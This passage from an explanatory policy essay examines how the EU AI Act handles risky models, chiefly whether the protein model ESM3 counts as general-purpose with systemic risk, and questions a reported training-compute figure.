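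Fable's classifiers for blocking hacking requests lie outside the weights, so they belong to the system rather than the model, yet they account for much of the reduction in the model's danger. A regulator that examined only the weights would find the same risk in Fable and Mythos. If it examined only the public product, it would miss the risk from stolen weights. The AI Office can examine both the model and the product when the same company makes them.

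### ESM3, a general model without human language

Some models may be dangerous without being general in the sense the EU had in mind. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the sequence and a desired function, and the model fills in the rest. This lets it design new proteins, predict their structures and annotate known ones with little extra training.

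Qureshi and colleagues compared these abilities with a seven-step account of how someone might carry out a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Based on the model's documentation, they judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They did not measure whether anyone would succeed more often with ESM3, and they acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

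Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 appears to escape meaningful regulation under the Act. The Act's preamble does suggest that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion weights and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights. The Act also lists biological sequences among the kinds of input to consider when judging systemic risk. But the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, and the guidelines' criteria for that include generating language, on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models trained only to play chess or to simulate weather or other physical systems.

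The same disagreement makes AlphaFold hard to classify, but here it has legal consequences. ESM3 performs many tasks, all involving proteins. If performing many tasks within one field counts as generality, the Commission could already apply the rules for general-purpose models to it. The Commission's guidelines allow for individual assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

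Their argument contains a doubtful figure. They report that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the general-purpose indicator. They also report that this version has 1.4 billion weights and trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the usual estimate gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about a fifteenth of the indicator. The higher figure fits the largest version much better, since that version has 98 billion weights and would have needed about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train on the same data once.

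The difference matters because they are mainly concerned about the smallest version, the only one anyone can download. If the Commission removed the language requirement from its guidelines, the largest version would meet the compute indicator, but the downloadable one probably would not. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through its own service, with safety filters. A compute threshold would therefore single out the version that is already easiest to control.

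Rules based on use work no better here. Protein design is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and someone planning an attack would not declare it. Wang and colleagues' advice to consider the whole chain of events is more useful, because an attacker who has designed a protein on a computer still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments could, for example, require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. That would help no matter which model the attacker used, and even if they used none.

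To address the gap in the Act in the short term, Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 as a systemic risk and revise its guidelines to match. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though these would not stop misuse within its borders. None of these measures would remove the copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

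Their most far-reaching proposal is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model for its dangerous capabilities, whether or not it was general-purpose. This would fit the evidence on narrow models better, since a drug-discovery model far smaller than ESM3 proposed nerve agents, but it would be harder to administer. A regulator can estimate training compute from two numbers, while finding dangerous capabilities in specialised models requires knowing which ones to test and what to test them for.
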